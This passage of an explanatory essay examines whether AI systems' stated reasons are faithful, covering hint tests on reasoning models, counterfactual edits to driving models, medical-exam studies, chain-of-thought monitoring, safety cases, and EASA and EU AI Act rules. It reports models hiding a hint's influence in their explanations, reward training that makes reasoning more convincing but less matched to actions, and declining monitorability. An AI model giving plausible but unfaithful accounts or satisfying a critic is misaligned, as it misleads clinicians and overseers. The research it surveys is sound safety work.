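DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he used a broader criterion for acknowledging a hint. The rate also depended on the judging method. For the expert-opinion hint, a language model judge gave the 53.9 per cent in the table, while a procedure that began with a keyword search gave 97.3 per cent. A supplier that quotes a single rate should therefore also state the wording of the hints and how it counted acknowledgements.

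Some accounts may leave out the hint because it didn't influence the answer. A model can switch its answer for unrelated reasons and happen to choose the hinted option. Young also tried a cue without words, moving the target answer to the top of the list, and this produced 186 switches. If about that many of the 650 switches in the first row were accidental, and none of those accounts mentioned the hint, then the hint was mentioned in about 50 per cent of the remaining cases, rather than 35.5.

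In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. A clinician who sees only the final answer would miss most of these references, so a hospital should at least keep the full chain for later review.

The hint test is good at exposing omissions because the researchers planted the cause themselves, but it can't show that the rest of an account is accurate. A high rate of disclosing planted hints is also little evidence that a system would disclose influences nobody planted, such as a patient's age.

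### Editing the reasons

In the intervention test, researchers change a model's written reasoning but keep the question or scene the same. They then let the model continue from the altered text and check whether its answer or action changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. If the answer stayed the same, they took the reasoning to have been written after the fact. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions this measure. A capable model may reach the answer without any written steps, and it will then look unfaithful because it is good at the task.

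A driving model outputs a path, which can change by any amount. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore measured the average distance D between corresponding points on two paths. Any rewording might disturb the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

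Δ = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

For example, if reversing the stated decision moves the path by 1.5 metres and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.4 metres, the change in meaning accounts for the other 1.1 metres.

A large Δ shows that the text helps to produce the path, though the text may still omit other influences. A small Δ is harder to interpret, because the text can name the right cause of an action without influencing the action itself. Suppose a car's cameras show a pedestrian, and the car writes that it is stopping for her and stops. A tester changes the text to say that the road is clear, and the car still stops because she is in the images. A car that drove on because of the false sentence would score better on this test but be less safe. To check the stated cause, the tester has to remove the pedestrian from the images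 and run the model again.

### Driving models

Manalu and colleagues tested four driving models by editing their text and, for three of them, also removing objects from the images. The table shows how much further each edit moved the path than a paraphrase did, as a percentage of how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras. The last column shows how often the path ended on the left or right when the model had announced a move to that side. ORION's figures come from different scenes, and it announced too few such moves to judge how often its path matched.

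| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten as a different one | Decision copied from another scene | Announced side matches path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 4% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | about 0 | 1% | – |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 14% | 71 of 155 |

The presence of text affected AutoVLA's and ORION's paths more than its content did. Replacing AutoVLA's reasoning with meaningless dots also moved its path more than rewriting the decision did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to meaning, but rewriting its decision still moved its path by only 0.64 metres on average. For comparison, slowing gently at 0.5 m/s² for six seconds shifts a path by an average of 3 metres. Some of the edits concerned steering, though, where a smaller shift would be natural.

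A model's text can match its actions even when the text has little effect on them. On a second set of scenes, AutoVLA's path matched the side it announced in 187 of 202 cases, probably because the text and the path both follow from the same images and driving instruction, such as to turn left. Alpamayo-1.5's path does respond to its text, but it ends on the announced side about as often as expected by chance. The two checks therefore rank the models in opposite orders, and an engineer who ran only one would be wrong to assume the same ranking on the other.

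The Alpamayo models may be better than their last column suggests. Manalu and colleagues looked only at which side the path ended on, and several of their examples involve a small movement around a stopped truck or a barrier. A car that moves left around a truck could still end up on the right if it returns to its lane or follows a bend to the right. A fairer test would measure the car's position within its lane as it passes the obstacle.

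The text results were more encouraging when objects were removed from scenes, because the new reasoning never treated the missing object as still there. However, the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning first described a move to the right around a truck and then, with the truck gone, a move to the left for another vehicle, but the car's path hardly changed. The researchers do not report how often this happened. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites the opposite failure in Alpamayo-R1. Small changes to the images altered the car's actions, in some cases causing collisions, but its stated reasons stayed the same, so software that monitored only the text would not have detected the problem.

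In some designs, the text cannot influence the car's path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, describes systems that generate the text and the path from the same visual features without using the text to plan the path, partly because generating long text is too slow for driving. An investigator should check the design documents to see whether the text could affect the path before treating the car's stated reasons as causes of its actions.

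Developers can train a model so that its stated reasoning and its actions agree. NVIDIA did this with a small version of Alpamayo-R1 by rewarding reasoning that was graded well, paths that matched the reasoning, and safe paths. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5, and a set of rules checked whether the path matched it.

| Training | Grade for reasoning | Match between reasoning and path | Close encounters with other road users |
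|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and match | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the reasoning, the text became more convincing but matched the driving less well. A developer who judged the explanations by reading them would have thought they had improved. Rewarding the match between text and driving fixed this by NVIDIA's own measure, but the AutoVLA results show that a good match does not prove that the text affects the path.

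It is also unclear how far the improvement carries over to the models outsiders can test. Manalu and colleagues describe the released Alpamayo-R1 as trained by imitation alone. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained further with rewards and still did poorly on left and right. However, NVIDIA's rules covered speed as well as steering, so the two measures are not directly comparable. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tries another remedy, rewarding a driving model when a separately trained critic judges its reasoning faithful. The driving model may learn only to satisfy the critic, so an independent intervention test should follow.

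### Medical models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. When the researchers added a hint stating that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from around 90 per cent to between 15 and 27 per cent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51 per cent of cases, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. The researchers counted mentions with a word search, which may have missed subtle ones.

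Claude's greater openness did not make it more resistant to the wrong hint, which it still followed 80 per cent of the time. But that openness would give an attentive clinician a chance to notice the hint's influence. That matters most when the clinician did not type the hint, for instance when hospital software adds a referral letter with a mistaken diagnosis to the prompt.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried a cue that had almost no effect. They showed the models sample questions whose correct answer was always option B. The models then wrongly chose B in only 1 or 2 per cent of cases. No explanation mentioned the pattern, and this omission was faithful because the pattern had so little influence on the answers.

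In another experiment, the models had to support each step of their reasoning with a passage copied from the question. The researchers blanked out these passages one at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer. The researchers interpret this as likely, but not definitive, evidence that the explanations were unfaithful.

This test changed the evidence, not the reasoning itself, and there is a harmless explanation for the low figure. If a fever, a cough and an X-ray all point to pneumonia, removing any one of them should not change the diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing evidence corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones, and the overall accuracy of all three models fell slightly.

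*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal activity. The closest thing to a causal test that it identified in clinical research covers only multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown how faithful the reasons in an ordinary clinical note would be.

### Explanation or warning sign?

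*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from such results that stated reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. On this view, developers who present a chain of thought as the explanation of a decision have not shown that it is one.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that an account can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text cannot contain everything a network computed. It reports that, in some settings, models that could write more mentioned hints in up to 90 per cent of cases. The argument is reasonable for a text meant to give only a rough idea of how a model works. It is weaker when one factor decides the case, because a clinician can be misled if the system's answer depended on the referral letter and its account leaves that out.

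Looking inside the model may eventually settle some of these cases. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal concepts active when a model writes its reasons with those active when it answers directly. They then switched off the shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They conclude that similarity alone does not reliably measure faithfulness, so this approach also needs an intervention.

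Other researchers value stated reasons mainly for monitoring. Young credits Baker and colleagues with the argument that a chain of thought can be useful without mirroring the computation, as long as it correlates with dangerous behaviour. If a system wrote down 60 per cent of its dangerous plans, a monitor that read the text could stop many accidents, although harmless-looking text would not rule out a dangerous plan.

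The case for monitoring is strongest when a model cannot do the task without writing out the steps. Suppose a language model has to calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, and fails unless it writes down the intermediate results. A wrong weight would have to appear in the text, where a pharmacist or another program could catch it. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any steps, so the hint test covers a case where the text is least likely to reveal what caused the answer.

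A 2025 position paper by researchers from several competing companies, including OpenAI, called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

Engineers can check whether a system needs its written reasoning by deleting the text and measuring how much worse the system performs. Driving systems seem to have little need for it. NVIDIA's comparison model produced usable paths without writing anything, and deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text moved its path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did.

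## Can explanations count as evidence that a system is safe?

Before a hospital uses a model on patients, or an aircraft flies with one on board, someone has to decide that the model is safe enough. In many industries the developer supports that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer divides a broad claim into narrower ones until a test result, an analysis or an expert's judgement can support each of them. An explanation can be part of the evidence if it bears on the claim it is meant to support.

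### A safety case for the ventilator model

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents a partial safety case for a convolutional network that does the same job as the networks in McDermid and colleagues' ventilator example. The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement, "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Extubation is the removal of the breathing tube. If staff remove it too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the patient remains at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The supporting claims concern the data, the choice of algorithm, the training and the testing of the finished model. Explanations serve as evidence for three of these claims.

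One branch of the argument reads as follows.

| Part of the argument | Content | Evidence | Role of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model has learned a valid clinical association | The two supporting claims below | Indirect |
| Supporting claim | The explanation method is a reasonable choice | Written reasons for choosing DeepLIFT | None |
| Supporting claim | Clinical evidence supports the feature ranking | The ranking, published research and clinicians' opinions | Supplies the ranking that clinicians judge |

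The patient's level of sedation ranked first, followed by the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. A published weaning checklist also includes the patient's alertness and the oxygen and pressure settings, so the ranking agrees with clinical practice.

As with McDermid and colleagues' charts, however, nothing here shows that the ranking is faithful to the network. Jia and colleagues chose DeepLIFT because it copes with abrupt changes in the gradient and still credits a feature whose effect has levelled off. These are reasons to expect better results than from a plain gradient, but they don't replace a test on this model. The baseline also needs defending, because it combines the lowest value of every feature in the dataset, including pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and no living patient is likely to have all of these at once. A feature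 might rank high partly because most patients' values are far from its minimum.

A third supporting claim, that the ranking reflects what the network uses, would close the gap. A removal test that replaced the five top-ranked readings with realistic values from other patients could support it. Even then, this branch would support only the claim that the model uses sensible factors. Showing that the predictions are timely requires performance results and clinical trials. Jia and colleagues state that their evidence does not justify using the model on patients.

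Another branch uses counterfactuals as evidence of robustness. The model advised continued ventilation for a 78-year-old woman with a score of 0.93, where a score above 0.5 means "continue". A search program found three altered versions of her record that reversed the advice, and each changed at least five of the 25 features. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust in her case, but acknowledge that one patient is not enough.

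The search shows that five changes are enough to reverse the advice, but fewer might also be enough. The program selected for variety among its answers as well as for small changes. All three altered records had a lower pressure setting, a successful trial of breathing unaided and a different ventilator mode. A tester could run the model again with only those three changes. To prove that no smaller change reverses the advice, the developer would need an exhaustive search or formal verification, which proves mathematically how a model behaves over a range of inputs.

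The remaining explanation concerns the training data. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, and Jia and colleagues suspected that these failed extubations would teach the model to recommend removal too early. They trained one version with these patients and one without, and picked a test patient about whom the two disagreed. The version trained with the failures wrongly called this patient ready. The researchers then estimated how much each training example z had contributed to the error:

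I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on one case, ∇L is the gradient of that error with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive value means that giving z more weight in training would increase the error on the test patient. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were failed extubations, and the researchers excluded such patients from the final model's training data.

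This explanation influenced the design, but the evidence is weak because it comes mainly from one test patient, and the influence scores describe only what raised the error for that patient. Leaving out the failed extubations is also risky, because the hospital will keep treating such patients and the model will not have been trained on them. Keeping them in the data with the label "not ready" might have been safer. Comparing the versions on many failed extubations that neither had seen would support the choice better.

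Jia and colleagues also sketch a way to picture safety as a whole. They draw six axes, for performance, data management, human-machine interface, robustness, explainability and other safety controls, and treat the area inside the resulting hexagon as a rough measure of safety. For scores r₁ to r₆ the area is

(√3/4)(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₆ + r₆r₁)

If three scores are 1 and three are 0, the area is 0.87 when the high scores are next to each other and zero when they alternate, so the result depends on the order of the axes. A single total also lets good explanations compensate for poor performance. The branching argument is better in this respect, because every claim the conclusion needs must hold by itself.

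### EASA's objectives

Aviation has some of the most detailed official guidance on explanations. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) separates two kinds of explainability. The first is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need detailed insight into the model. The second is for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need to understand, while using the system, how it reached a result.

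The company seeking approval must list the engineers, authorities and investigators who need explanations (EXP-01), describe what each of them needs (EXP-02) and document the methods that will provide it (EXP-03). The explanations should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help to detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviours. The last aim is the hardest to meet, because a faulty model's explanations may all look normal to reviewers. EASA does not accept explanations in place of evidence about performance. It requires "learning assurance", a controlled process of data collection, training and testing, and regards explainability as impractical without it.

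Operators' explanations must have five attributes.

| Attribute | What EASA expects | EASA's advice on meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The explanation is clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) | Present it so that users perceive it correctly and can carry out their task |
| Relevance | Users can judge from it whether a decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12) | Include, for example, the system's goal, the factors it weighed and its data sources |
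| Level of abstraction | The amount of detail suits the task, the situation and the user (EXP-13 and EXP-14) | Be brief in urgent situations and fuller when workload is low |
| Timeliness | The explanation arrives when the user needs it (EXP-15 and EXP-16) | Tell the crew before lowering the landing gear, since this affects the aircraft's performance |
| Validity | The explanation is valid (EXP-17) | None |

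EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when a situation is time-critical, and recommends training pilots beforehand to interpret the system's behaviour themselves. This advice fits the evidence about operators under pressure. EASA's suggestion that users who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation is more questionable, because these users are likely to need the most help noticing the system's errors.

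The explanation that an operator needs also depends on how much the system does by itself.

| Level | What the system does | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves information, such as a display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules on cockpit design |
| 1B | Supports a decision, such as where to divert | Enough to help the user decide |
| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks, such as configuring the aircraft for landing | Enough to cooperate |
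| 2B | Works out a plan with the user, like a virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Acts alone unless someone overrides it | Enough to decide whether to override |
| 3B | Acts with no end user | None |

The last row follows from the definition, since an explanation for an operator has no reader if there is no operator. EASA still expects to require explanations for engineers, authorities and investigators at every level, including full autonomy. Their work matters more at level 3B, where no pilot can correct a mistake they missed.

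### The missing test of validity

EXP-17 requires the company to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" for every output relevant to the user's task. Issue 02 gives no means of compliance (a method that EASA expects to accept as proof) for this objective. A few other objectives lack one too, but the omission matters more here because the other four attributes are worth little without validity. A false explanation is more dangerous when it is clear, brief and prompt, because it is more convincing.

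Suppose an assistant recommends diverting to airport B and tells the pilot that the runway at airport A is too short. To test this explanation, the company could rerun the recorded case with a longer runway at A. If the system still rejects A, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The company could repeat the test on several hundred cases, across the weather and traffic conditions in which the system will operate, and report how many explanations pass. It would first have to define what makes an explanation valid, because the runway at A may be too short even if the system never used its length. The explanation would then be correct about the airport but would misstate why the system recommended B.

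EASA wrote in Issue 02 that it would complete the means of compliance using certification projects, industry standards and research, particularly the MLEAP project. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says MLEAP covers how well models generalise, whether data is complete and representative, and how robust models are. None of these topics concerns whether explanations are valid.

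EASA has since published two further proposals. Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 systems and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. Neither the announcement nor the conference paper mentions a method for showing that an explanation is valid. The paper states only that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context.

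In the other proposal, NPA 2025-07 (10 November 2025), EASA responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Its terms of reference take Issue 02, which has this gap, as the starting point. They also call for acceptable means of compliance, where a test of validity would naturally belong. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that explainability is one element of the proposed framework and that a second notice will connect the framework to existing aviation rules. Nothing in EASA's descriptions of the two proposals indicates that it has filled the gap. For now, a company would do best to agree on a test with EASA before it sees any results.

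The gap may also matter outside the EU. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, a special condition from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, cites EASA's framework, in which explainability is one of four building blocks.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the AI Act deal with explanations, and each protects a different person.

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output.

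Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The article does not require explanations, though they may help with some of these tasks.

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system may demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

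None of the articles sets a test for whether an explanation reflects the model. They also leave out some safety-critical systems. Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and it excludes critical infrastructure such as gas and electricity supply. The list includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general, so a patient on a ventilator might have no claim under Article 86. Aircraft and cars come under their own safety laws, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to them directly. The EU must take the requirements of those articles into account when it writes rules under the safety laws, as EASA is doing for aviation.

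The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to simplify how the Act takes effect, and the resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moves the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 86 is in a separate chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before the rules that define those systems take effect.

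Lawyers disagree about how much the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, adds to this. *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* (Loredan, 2026) calls the right to an explanation a fundamental but controversial requirement, while *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) says both the EU and UK versions uphold such a right for automated decisions that significantly affect people. In a credit-scoring case in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. On that reading, a merely plausible explanation would not satisfy the law.

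### Hospitals and road vehicles

Regulators of medical devices treat an explanation as one kind of information among several. In guiding principles from 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its British and Canadian counterparts define transparency as communicating a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can therefore seek approval for a model that nobody can explain, if the other evidence is good enough. Standards from England's health service require a safety case for health software, which can include explanations but does not have to.

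In the United States, an explanation can affect whether the FDA regulates a product as a device. Since 2016, the law has exempted some software that advises clinicians, on several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The explanation therefore helps to replace official review with a clinician's judgement. The experiment in which explanations did not clearly protect clinicians from a biased model suggests that displaying the basis is not enough. A developer claiming the exemption should show that clinicians who see the basis reject wrong recommendations.

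Carmakers work mainly from standards published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software and requires a safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a pedestrian detector missing someone while working as trained. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach to AI and calls for the manufacturer to build an assurance argument for it. An explanation could serve as evidence in that argument, as in the ventilator's safety case.

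A more specific document, ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers ways to evaluate explanations and their role in verification and validation (ISO/IEC, 2025). It applies to AI in general, so a carmaker would still have to decide which test suits a braking system and what score is good enough.

### Should performance be enough?

Some philosophers and doctors think that these efforts are misdirected. The philosopher Alex John London set out the case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). It can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

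1. Patients need tools that work reliably.
2. Good trials can show that a tool works even if nobody knows how. Doctors have used lithium to treat mood disorders for decades without a settled account of its mechanism.
3. Beliefs about mechanisms are often wrong, so they are weaker evidence than a trial.
4. Regulators should therefore insist on validated performance and should not turn down an accurate system because it is hard to explain.

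Medical history supports the premise about mechanisms. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of danger, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed them. The explanation of why these drugs should work was plausible, but a trial in the late 1980s found that two of them increased the number of deaths.

The premise about trials holds when doctors in the trial act on the model's advice, but developers often validate a model only on past records. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk. A trial could have exposed the danger of relying on this rule, but only by sending some asthmatic patients home. Reading the rule exposed the danger without putting anyone at risk. London can reply that a careful trial would stop at the first signs of harm, but developers still have good reason to look for such faults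 before a trial starts.

Trial results also carry over to new hospitals less reliably for models than for drugs. A lithium tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, but a model's inputs change with the scanner, the local record-keeping and the mix of patients. As the separation theorem shows, two models can perform identically in every test and still behave differently under untested conditions.

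Some failures are also too rare for trials to measure. If a system runs for n hours without failing, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Authorities expect catastrophic failures of a large aeroplane's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. This is a problem for London's position, but it does not much strengthen the case for explanations, because nobody can convert a heat map into a failure rate. Engineers usually deal with such failures by limiting the harm that one component can do, for example with an independent monitor.

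Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a narrower objection in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a model's output but not what the model found there, and clinicians tend to assume it found whatever they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend basing trust in individual decisions on thorough validation instead of explanations, though they still consider explanations useful for troubleshooting and auditing a model.

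Their view is compatible with the ventilator's safety case, in which developers and clinicians examine the explanations before anyone uses the model. It counts against a safety case that claims a clinician will catch the model's errors because the screen shows a heat map. The experiments with wrong advice also count against that claim, which would need its own trial with clinicians.

### Should the model itself be readable?

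Cynthia Rudin draws a different conclusion from the weakness of explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues for inherently interpretable models:

1. An explanation added afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, one could use the explanation instead of the model.
2. When lives are at stake, people should not have to rely on an account that may be wrong in the case before them.
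3. An interpretable model can usually be found that performs about as well, especially on tables of meaningful data.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

Rudin's objection that every added explanation must be wrong holds for explanations meant to replace the whole model, but a narrower statement can be exactly right. For example, it can be true that switching off the camera would silence an obstacle alarm, however complex the rest of the alarm is. The objection is strongest when readers take a narrow statement like this as a description of how the whole model works.

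Whether an approximate explanation is acceptable depends on its use. An engineer can test a doubtful heat map before acting on it, but a clinician at the bedside usually cannot. A readable model would not necessarily help the clinician do better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting its output. But showing people a model's workings made them worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much to take in. Estimating prices is not a safety task, but the result is a reason not to assume that a readable model is easy to supervise.

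The accuracy of interpretable models varies with the data and has to be measured by experiment. Jia and colleagues report an AUC of 0.923 for their convolutional network and 0.827 for logistic regression. Few clinicians would accept a drop that large to get a readable formula.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks. According to the safety case, the network outperforms intrinsically explainable methods, but the interpretable models that Jia and colleagues tested were logistic regression and a decision tree. They did not report results for a generalised additive model, which they list as interpretable and which came close to the best results on the pneumonia data. Their random forest scored 0.748, lower than the single decision tree's 0.808, which is unusual and raises the question of how carefully they tuned the models they compared with the network.

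Broader comparisons support Rudin's view for tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a formula based on individual pixels would not be readable. Some networks classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples, so a person can see which example each part resembles. But the network calculates the resemblance internally, and a person may not be able to tell why it rates two patches as similar.

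One can also agree with Rudin while accepting that interpretable models are less accurate. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* argues that a right to an explanation is feasible only with interpretable models, although it expects more complex models to be more accurate. Its argument is about people contesting decisions about themselves. In a ventilator or a car, lower accuracy can lead to deaths, so an interpretable model has to make the system safer as well as easier to understand.

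Safety depends on how many errors reach the patient. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and staff catch a fifth of its errors, which leaves 40. A readable model that is wrong in 60 cases would be safer if staff caught two-fifths of its errors, leaving 36, but more dangerous if they still caught only a fifth, leaving 48. A developer who chooses the complex model should therefore use the safety case to compare it with the best interpretable model, tuned with equal care, on both accuracy and the number of errors that staff miss when using each.
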